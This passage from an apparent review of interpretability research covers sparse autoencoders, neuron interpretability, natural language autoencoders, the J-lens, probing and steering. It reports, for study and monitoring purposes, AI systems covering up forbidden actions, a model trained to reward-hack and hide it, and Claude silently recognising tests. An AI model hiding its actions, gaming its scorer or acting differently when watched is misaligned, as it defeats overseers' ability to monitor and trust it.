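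The problem may be treating directions as concepts at all, however they are found. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, learned a single vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each produce one task when added alone but produce an unrelated task when added together. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction stood for a concept and its length for the concept's intensity. However, Hewitt had to search for these vectors, and a network may never produce anything like them in ordinary use. The results show that not every direction keeps one meaning, but the directions a network normally uses still might.

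### The return to neurons

A realist who no longer trusts SAEs can go back to neurons. In a transformer's feedforward blocks (MLPs), a fixed function acts on each neuron separately, so the activations there cannot be rotated without changing the computation, although those in the residual stream can. These neurons are therefore variables of the network by construction. Researchers gave up on them because they seemed impossible to interpret.

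In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this view was largely a mistake. Cammarata had helped establish it with early work on the image classifier InceptionV1, whose neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the standard example of polysemanticity. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share at 99% to 100% after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. If so, the neurons were hard to interpret because of the old design and weak tools rather than because there were too few of them.

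Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

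The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the jump does not measure progress. Cammarata says the number depends on how many of the weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched it grow would count one job, while someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup with an obvious interest in the conclusion.

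There is other evidence, some of it independent. Before the essay appeared, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that feedforward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert blocks on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easy standard, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

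Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret neurons by what they contribute to the output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to both software and scripture, but its effect on the output is simple. An automated description based on its inputs did not mention John.

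Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread out, in that making a model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. (In a companion post, they use neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.)

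The 1% figure is the best evidence so far against the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but it counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron that serves different concepts on different occasions would not count as mixed. The figure also depends on a method, because although neurons are part of the network, their labels come from the *J-lens*, a readout that averages how small changes in a model's intermediate state affect its later processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute noise that corrupts this average.

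SAEs would still have a use even if individual neurons were interpretable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, because the need for compression is much greater there, but not in MLP neurons, because interference would create too much noise. If that is right, the results on neurons and the theory of superposition describe different parts of the same model, and researchers will still need to separate overlapping directions to interpret the residual stream.

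Critics raised more basic objections to the essay in an MIT Technology Review article, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and said that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

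Potts's description "hunch" was fair in October, and the November studies have since provided quantitative support for parts of the essay. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other, because a description of when a neuron fires leaves out how it works with all the others. For example, if two units encode a bit as their XOR, each unit can have a clear label even though the labels don't describe the bit. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

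### The laboratories change course

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat complete decomposition as their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems whose solutions would directly make advanced AI safer. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and the useful results so far had come from a very incomplete understanding of the networks.

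Nanda and colleagues also blamed the way the field had measured progress. SAE researchers had competed to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. The team now wants to test each project on a task with a clear result, and to try simple methods such as prompting and probing first. They concede that this could miss breakthroughs that undirected research might find, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research to do. They cut back on SAEs because the results did not justify the field's level of investment, but they remain interested in using SAEs to look for signs of scheming.

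A year later, Anthropic's reasons had more to do with urgency. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. A monitor that reads activations could help before anyone has a complete list of features, if it picks up the information the model is acting on.

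## Meaning with and without an outside decoder

A monitor that reads activations is useful only if its reports match what the activations stand for. Neither a bit count nor a label guarantees this, because both depend on something outside the activations. The bit count depends on which property someone chose to measure, and the label depends on a decoder someone trained. This leaves open whether activations mean anything by themselves or only to whoever reads them.

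### Many contents and no errors

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, a view that *Readout Representation* associates with the philosopher Fred Dretske. But a state usually carries information about many things at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs contained a copyright tag. If horses and tags always occurred together, the classifier's states would carry equal information about both, and measuring the amount of information could not determine which one a state represented.

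Bit counts also don't show whether a representation is correct. Marstaller and colleagues hold that representations can misrepresent the world, but their measure R (the information internal states add to the current sensor readings) can be the same whether they do or not. Suppose one agent has a memory unit that reads 1 when the block moves left and 0 when it moves right, and another agent has the same unit with the values reversed. R is 1 bit for both, but if the rest of each network treats 1 as "left", the second agent goes the wrong way every time.

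Occasional errors contribute negative terms to the information calculation. When a copy of a fair bit is right 90% of the time, a correct reading raises the probability of the true value from 0.5 to 0.9, which is worth log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. A wrong reading lowers it to 0.1, which is worth log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average over all readings is 0.53 bits. Defining misrepresentation as the negative cases would have an odd result, because a unit that is wrong 90% of the time would misrepresent only in the 10% of cases when it is right.

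The reversed memory is wrong because of how the rest of the agent responds to it. Teleological accounts of meaning, such as Ruth Millikan's, define a state's content by its function for whatever uses it. Marstaller and colleagues' claim is defensible on such an account, but the evidence for it would have to come from the agent's behaviour, not from R.

### Content from the pattern of connections

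Lässig looks for content in the relations among a network's units, so that it would not depend on any user. The motive is a puzzle about consciousness. Someone who sees a red square cannot equally well be seeing a green triangle, depending on who decodes the brain state. If brain states alone determine experience, they must fix their own content. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as

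H(I|R),

the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once one knows the representation R (here not the measure of the same name). If a unit could stand for any of ten digits with equal probability, its ambiguity is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If only one digit is possible, it is 0.

To test the idea, Lässig trained networks to classify handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units and tried to work out which unit stood for which digit, using only a table of how similar the incoming weights were for each pair of output units. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels into a reference table. For each of ten test networks, a program then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the units and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference.

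This method identified every unit in networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random hidden units during training. It identified 38% in networks trained without dropout and 12% in untrained networks, compared with 10% for guessing. From the 38% accuracy, we can conclude only that the ambiguity is at most about 2.9 bits. Both groups of trained networks classified digits about equally well, so a network can use a unit reliably even if the unit's connections hardly reveal what it stands for.

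With only two units, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A and so cannot tell them apart. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added units. The method also worked when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers. In a separate test, a trained decoder used first-layer weights to predict how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an R² of 0.84 without dropout and 0.70 with it.

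The five labelled networks closely resemble an outside decoder. Lässig replies that a file format such as JPEG is an arbitrary convention, whereas matching discovers a pattern that training produces repeatedly across networks. Training does produce that pattern, but the word "four" isn't part of it. Lässig accepts that the experiments actually measure H(I|R,C), where the context C includes the dataset and the kind of content to decode.

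Suppose someone rearranged the pixels of every training image in the same way. These networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so they would learn just as well, and their output units would typically show the same pattern of similarities. Matching would still label one unit "4", although the network had never received an image that looked like a 4. The connections narrow down a unit's role relative to the other nine, but the label also depends on context, which the reference networks provide.

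Lässig suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context too. One decoder distinguished dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time. But it also learned from labelled examples, so a universal decoder would still rely on a reference set, though a larger one.

### Content as what a reader can recover

*Readout Representation* accepts the reader and makes it part of the definition. A state h represents a signal s if a readout procedure π returns that signal:

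s = π(h).

The state misrepresents if π returns something other than the true signal. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, and the report is the readout, the visual state misrepresents the rope as a snake. Under a theory that defines content by its cause, the state would represent a rope, because a rope produced it. The definition also covers dreams, in which a state can represent a dog with no dog present. The paper does not count this as misrepresentation in the strict sense, because there is no stimulus to misrepresent.

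To rule out trivial cases, the definition also requires that the readout get at least two different signals right in the same context. Oddly, if the readout takes 1 to mean "left" and the memory is always reversed, the memory does not count as misrepresenting anything, because the readout never gets a signal right. If the reversal fails 10% of the time, the readout meets the requirement in those cases, and the memory misrepresents the signal the other 90% of the time.

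The paper's experiments use a powerful readout, which searches for the input whose internal state best matches a given one. In the lower and middle layers of the image classifier VGG19, this search recovered images accurately even after added noise had moved the state to a correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) of 0.7 from the original. A single image therefore corresponds to a wide region of states, most of which may never be produced by any image.

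The definition solves the problem of error by making content relative to a reader, so it cannot also give each state a single content. A decoder trained on a person's visual cortex might return "rope" while the person reports "snake", and the same state would then represent both. The network also could not do the search itself, since the search requires a copy of the network and many rounds of trial and error.

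### Translating activations into English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which turns an activation vector into a short English text and then rebuilds the vector from the text alone. An NLA's code consists of words, whereas someone has to name a sparse autoencoder's latents after training.

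An NLA has two modules, which both start as copies of the language model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a vector h in the place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

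‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to smaller errors earn a higher reward and become more likely.

This objective does not require readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both modules on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbalizer for departing too far from that style. They measure reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average vector and 1 for a perfect one. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

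The explanations also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions about the text, the accuracy of answers based on the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The practical results of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are more impressive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began, which led researchers to look for and find training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. In another test, AI auditors investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA discovered the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time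 without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

Anthropic also reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the explanations indicated that Claude was aware of being tested, although it hardly ever wrote this in its output. For ordinary conversations the figure was under 1%. Because the model's beliefs can't be observed directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. The results are good evidence that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but weaker evidence that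 this state is a belief about being tested.

### From a good reconstruction to a true explanation

A reconstruction score measures whether a text identifies the state, not whether the text's ordinary meaning is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "red" whenever the activation encodes blue and "blue" whenever it encodes red, and the reconstructor learns to undo the swap. Reconstruction is then perfect even though every explanation is false. This is the same case as the reversed copy of a bit, with English words in place of 0 and 1.

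Codes of this sort occur in small experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the modules developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Where there was a code, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

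Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. A code based on exact wording or order is therefore unlikely. However, a code that swaps "red" and "blue" could survive translation into French, so an independent reconstructor is the better test.

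Invented claims are a more common problem. Dingeto changed individual claims in explanations from a released NLA for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction score seems to reflect the gist of an explanation much more than its details.

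Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained an NLA for the same model on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on honest summaries, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible. For the honestly trained NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

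Zhang and Turner suggest that the FVE was high because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. More encouragingly, when they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping reconstruction.

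Their model was small, and larger ones seem to do better. They report that the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details, even though the NLA's FVE was only 0.61.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four released NLAs for open models. A language model that saw only the explanations picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in them. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. (In the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.)

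The 75% figure measures support from the text, not truth about the activation. If a model plans to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit", a correct description of the plan could count as unsupported because the word has not appeared yet. But many of the claims are plain errors, such as invented names for people in the text.

Lek and colleagues also show that the usual reward can fail to reflect true information. If an activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south, always with length 1, the explanation "east or west" supplies 1 bit, but the reconstructor still has to output a single direction. If it chooses east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The best average without any explanation is also 2, so the extra bit doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version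 of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. If the noisy version leaves east and north about equally likely, "east or west" identifies east as the answer. On Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations remained about as useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and offer some evidence in response. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. False claims were usually related to the text, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods. For instance, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation and added the resulting change in the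 reconstruction to the model's activations. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks cover claims about the text but not about what a state does. Their example is an explanation that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the state, so the explanation could get a good reconstruction score even if the claim about softening bad news were false. They also object that independent confirmation is hardest to get where it matters most. In the auditing test, researchers knew the hidden motive because they had planted it, but with a deployed model they would have no known answer to check against.

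It is also unclear how much of an explanation comes from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat earlier methods for describing activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on their own evaluations too. They use these evaluations to compare NLAs with one another, and argue that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw inferences because it receives a single activation instead of the whole text. However, the verbalizer is a full language model, so it can still guess at content that the activation doesn't contain.

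NLAs are therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. In the language-switching case, for example, the faulty training data existed regardless of what the explanations contained.

### Reading a state through the network's own output

An NLA can develop a private code because the meaning of its words depends on how its two trained models use them. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, avoids this by reading activations through the network's own output vocabulary. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it to find words that a model is disposed to produce, now or later.

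A language model's last step multiplies the final layer's state by a fixed matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. To read an earlier state h from layer ℓ in the same way, one has to know how changes at that layer carry through to the end. The J-lens calculates this effect for 1,000 prompts, at the current position and all later ones, and averages the results into a matrix:

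J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens form a short list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, such as how the model uses a concept in that context.

An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose a middle layer stores "rabbit" as (0, 1), but the output step associates "rabbit" with (1, 0) and "table" with (0, 1). The logit lens would return "table". If the layers in between swap the two coordinates, J_ℓ does the same, and the J-lens returns "rabbit".

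Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains why one might expect such intermediate states. A model computing (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps would naturally represent 7 somewhere, even though 7 is in neither the question nor the answer.

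The J-lens comes closer than an NLA to defining content by how the rest of the network uses a state. Its words describe the state's average effect on what the model writes, so they are not arbitrary labels. But the effect on a particular prompt can differ from the average, and inferring "the model thinks the scenario is fake" from "this state makes 'fake' more likely" still requires interpretation. The lens also finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the method on a much smaller and older model.

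A model can also use a concept in a form that the lens misses, so it may still be using a concept when the word is missing from the lens's list. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, describes an intervention on Claude's representation of "Spanish". Afterwards the model answered one question with "Victor Hugo", a French writer, but it still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. The intervention seems to have changed the information that the model uses for reports and reasoning, but not whatever keeps its sentences in Spanish.

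## Testing use by removing, disabling and steering

A probe only reads a network's state, so it could not have shown how altering Claude's representation of "Spanish" affected its answers. To find out which behaviour depends on a piece of information, researchers have to change the state and see what the network does next. They can remove the information, switch off the units that hold it, or push the state towards a different value.

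### Readable but unused

Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that showed the problem with probes in language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

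Suppose two activations in a layer are both 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but the next layer is connected only to the first. A probe that reads the second activation always identifies the noun's number correctly, yet setting that activation to zero doesn't change the output. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call such an encoding *spurious* and one that the model relies on *functional*. They looked for functional encodings with *amnesic probing*, a method from Elazar and colleagues that erases a property from a model's states and then tests the model on a task that requires that property.

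### Erasing grammatical number

Lasri and colleagues used BERT, a model that predicts missing words. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", it should give "goes" a higher probability than "go". They chose this task because solving it requires information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

The first step is to train a linear probe to tell singular from plural, using the 768 activations at one word in one layer. The probe learns one weight for each activation, and these weights form a direction θ. The second step removes from each state r whatever lies along that direction:

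r′ = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ,

where θ·r means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. With only two activations, let θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1). Then θ·r = 10 and θ·θ = 25, so

r′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6).

The probe's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. It would be 0 for any starting state, so this probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. A new probe might still succeed with a different direction, so the researchers train another one on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes fail. At the subject noun, this took between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer.

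Finally, the model continues from the altered states and fills in the blank. For comparison, the researchers remove the same number of random directions. From layer 1 onwards, random removal never cost more than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Removing number often cost far more:

| Layer | Accuracy lost after removal at the noun (points) | Accuracy lost after removal at the blank (points) |
|---|---|---|
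| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

BERT therefore uses a linear encoding of number, first at the noun and later at the blank. In layer 7, a linear probe could read the verb's number from the blank almost perfectly, but removing it there didn't lower accuracy. BERT may still have used that information, because later layers could recover the number from the noun or from other words. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell where the loss of information was irreversible.

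In layer 8, removal at either position lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, although the model must have held the number somewhere to answer correctly, probably at other words. When the researchers stopped the blank from attending to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but when they stopped every word from attending to it, accuracy fell by up to 40. Blocking attention in just one layer had almost no effect. Anyone who tested one position or one layer at a time could easily have concluded that number did not matter there.

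In the same experiment, a single linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number from both, but removing its directions did little harm at the blank. Removing directions learned from nouns alone had no effect at the blank, and removing those learned from verbs had none at the noun. Removing directions learned from the other word class is a better control than removing random ones, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space is unlikely to matter for anything, whereas these directions came from the same procedure and did carry number somewhere in the model.

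Amnesic probing removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. BERT's nonlinear layers might still extract grammatical number from what is left, so a removal that doesn't hurt the model's performance is weak evidence that the property is unused. Lasri and colleagues mention two methods that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022. Both optimize the removal against a probe trained to recover the property, and one extends this beyond linear probes.

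More recently, developers have tried to remove knowledge from a model permanently by training it further. A fall in performance can be misleading here too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained in this way to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

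### Predicting damage from recordings

Switching off every combination of units soon becomes impractical, so it would help if an information measure could predict the damage from recordings alone. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed *relay information* for this purpose. Let X be the digit in a picture, A the network's answer, Y_R the hidden units under test and Y₀ all the other hidden units. Then

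I_R = I(X;A|Y₀) − I(X;A|Y_R,Y₀).

The first term is the information the digit and the answer still share once we know the other units. The second is the information they still share once we know every hidden unit. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden units determine the answer, so the second term is zero (apart from rounding) and relay information equals the first term.

If a bit passes through the network as the XOR of two units, each unit scores 1 bit, although neither carries any information alone. The score therefore detects information that measuring units one by one would miss. But suppose two units hold identical copies of the bit and only the first is connected to the output. Each scores 0 because the other holds the same bit, yet only switching off the first removes the bit from the output. No measure based on recordings could tell these two units apart, since their activations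 are always equal.

Hintze and Adami compared two networks that recognised handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden units. They trained one on all ten digits and assembled the other from ten networks, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise one digit, so they knew in advance which units did what. They sorted each unit's activations into two groups to calculate relay information, and switched units off by setting them to 0. Testing every possible set of units, more than one million in all, took about 24 hours. A search that discarded the least informative unit at each step took 30 seconds, and fewer than 0.9% of sets had more relay information than those it found.

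Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage from switching units off in the composite network, and at least 45% in the ordinary network. Hintze and Adami attribute the gap to information being spread over more units in the ordinary network, where many units relayed information but losing any one did little damage.

The wiring probably contributes as well. In the composite network, each pair of hidden units connects to a single output, so information about a digit has one main route, and switching off a unit affects only that route. In the ordinary network, every hidden unit feeds all ten outputs, so switching one off can disrupt answers unrelated to the information it relays. The 45% is therefore the better guide to what relay information can predict in trained networks, although it comes from a very small network.

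Some of the unexplained damage may come from how researchers switch units off. Hintze and Adami discuss a unit whose activation is always 1. It carries no information, but forcing it to −1 could change the output for every picture, because later units were trained with that constant input. They chose 0 because it comes closest to deleting the unit. But 0 is the middle of a tanh unit's range, and the unit may rarely take that value.

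### Randomising a whole layer

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, build an intervention into the measure itself. Their *effective information* is

EI = I(L₁;L₂ | do(L₁ = random)),

where L₁ and L₂ are neighbouring layers and "do" means that the experimenter sets the activations. Every unit in L₁ gets a random value, independent of the others, with all values equally likely. Since the experimenter created all the variation in L₁, any information that L₂ shares with it must have come through the connections. In the example of the two copies, randomising breaks the agreement between them. The connected unit then shares information with the output and the unconnected one shares none.

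For a single connection, effective information is low when the weight is small, peaks at a weight of about 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU, and then falls as the receiving unit saturates. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that the most important weights in a network may therefore not be the largest ones. However, they bin the activations, and binning produced the same rise and fall in the information bottleneck dispute. Their curves had the same shape with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins but different heights, so effective information is best understood as a measure of influence at a chosen level of precision.

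In networks trained to classify iris flowers or digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest and was generally flat once the networks had begun to overfit. Each measurement took ten million random samples, even though no hidden layer had more than six units, so the method is far from usable on language models.

The main weakness of effective information as a test of use is that its random values ignore the data. In a working network, activations are correlated, and most combinations of independent random values never occur. Effective information therefore measures how much the connections could transmit, but not whether they transmit anything about digits when the network processes an image of one. Relay information is measured on the actual task, but it cannot distinguish a unit the network uses from an unused unit that carries the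 same information. Neither measure can replace switching units off while the network performs the task.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

*Steering* means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the best-known case, in which researchers turned up a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. One might infer that a feature's effects match what activates it.

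Features with similar descriptions often don't have the same effect on a model's answer. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features whose descriptions looked alike, but only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when turned down. One group, for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that seemed to be about blue.

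In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent each SAE latent's effect is across contexts. In each context where a latent was active, they ran the language model Gemma-2-2B once with the SAE's reconstruction of its activations and once with the same reconstruction minus that latent. Comparing with the original activations would have mixed in the SAE's reconstruction error. The latent's effect in that context is the difference between the two runs in the scores for all possible next tokens. If a latent does the same thing in every context, these differences all point in the same direction.

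Some of the latents came from a task about facts, such as which country a city is in. Others came from tasks whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a random word or completing a rule about invented creatures. The model clearly used the second group. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents together from one SAE, accuracy on a task that attached labels to trigger words fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

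Yet only three of the 239 latents selected for the prompt-based tasks had effects that pointed in a single direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the analysis found no definable shape for the remaining 159. Of the 10,632 fact-related latents with enough data, only 25 had effects in a single direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE design, had some low-dimensional structure.

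A latent that helps the model copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effects should be scattered. The selection method makes this outcome even more likely, because it picked latents that were active in at least 90% of examples, whatever the answer was. The study therefore shows that a latent can be involved in copying without changing the output in a fixed way, not that such latents are meaningless. A fixed push is unlikely to control this kind of operation. These results come from one layer of one fairly small model.

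Researchers disagree about how well SAE features steer models compared with other methods. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues in which simpler methods often did better, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The results may depend partly on which features researchers pick. Hoang and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish features that mainly track input patterns from those with an understandable effect on the output.

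Shone and Dunlap steered open models without training anything, using the fixed vectors that individual feedforward neurons add to the residual stream. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions, and the neurons' contributions as shown by the J-lens. The vectors worked about as well as trained methods, even though they need no labelled examples.

Successful steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated" steering vector because it adds its vector only when the context activates it. A researcher who steers with the vector skips that condition, so the experiment shows how the vector can affect the output but not when the model would have used it. Success also doesn't establish what the vector means, as Hewitt's vector for four different tasks showed.

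### Straight lines and curves

Steering usually adds a vector to a state, which moves the state in a straight line and can produce a state that the network never reaches on its own. If the circle of weekdays in a language model has a radius of 1 and the seven days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. That point is far from all seven days, and training has not required the model to handle such a state.

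In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the internal states for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the state from one day to another in small steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

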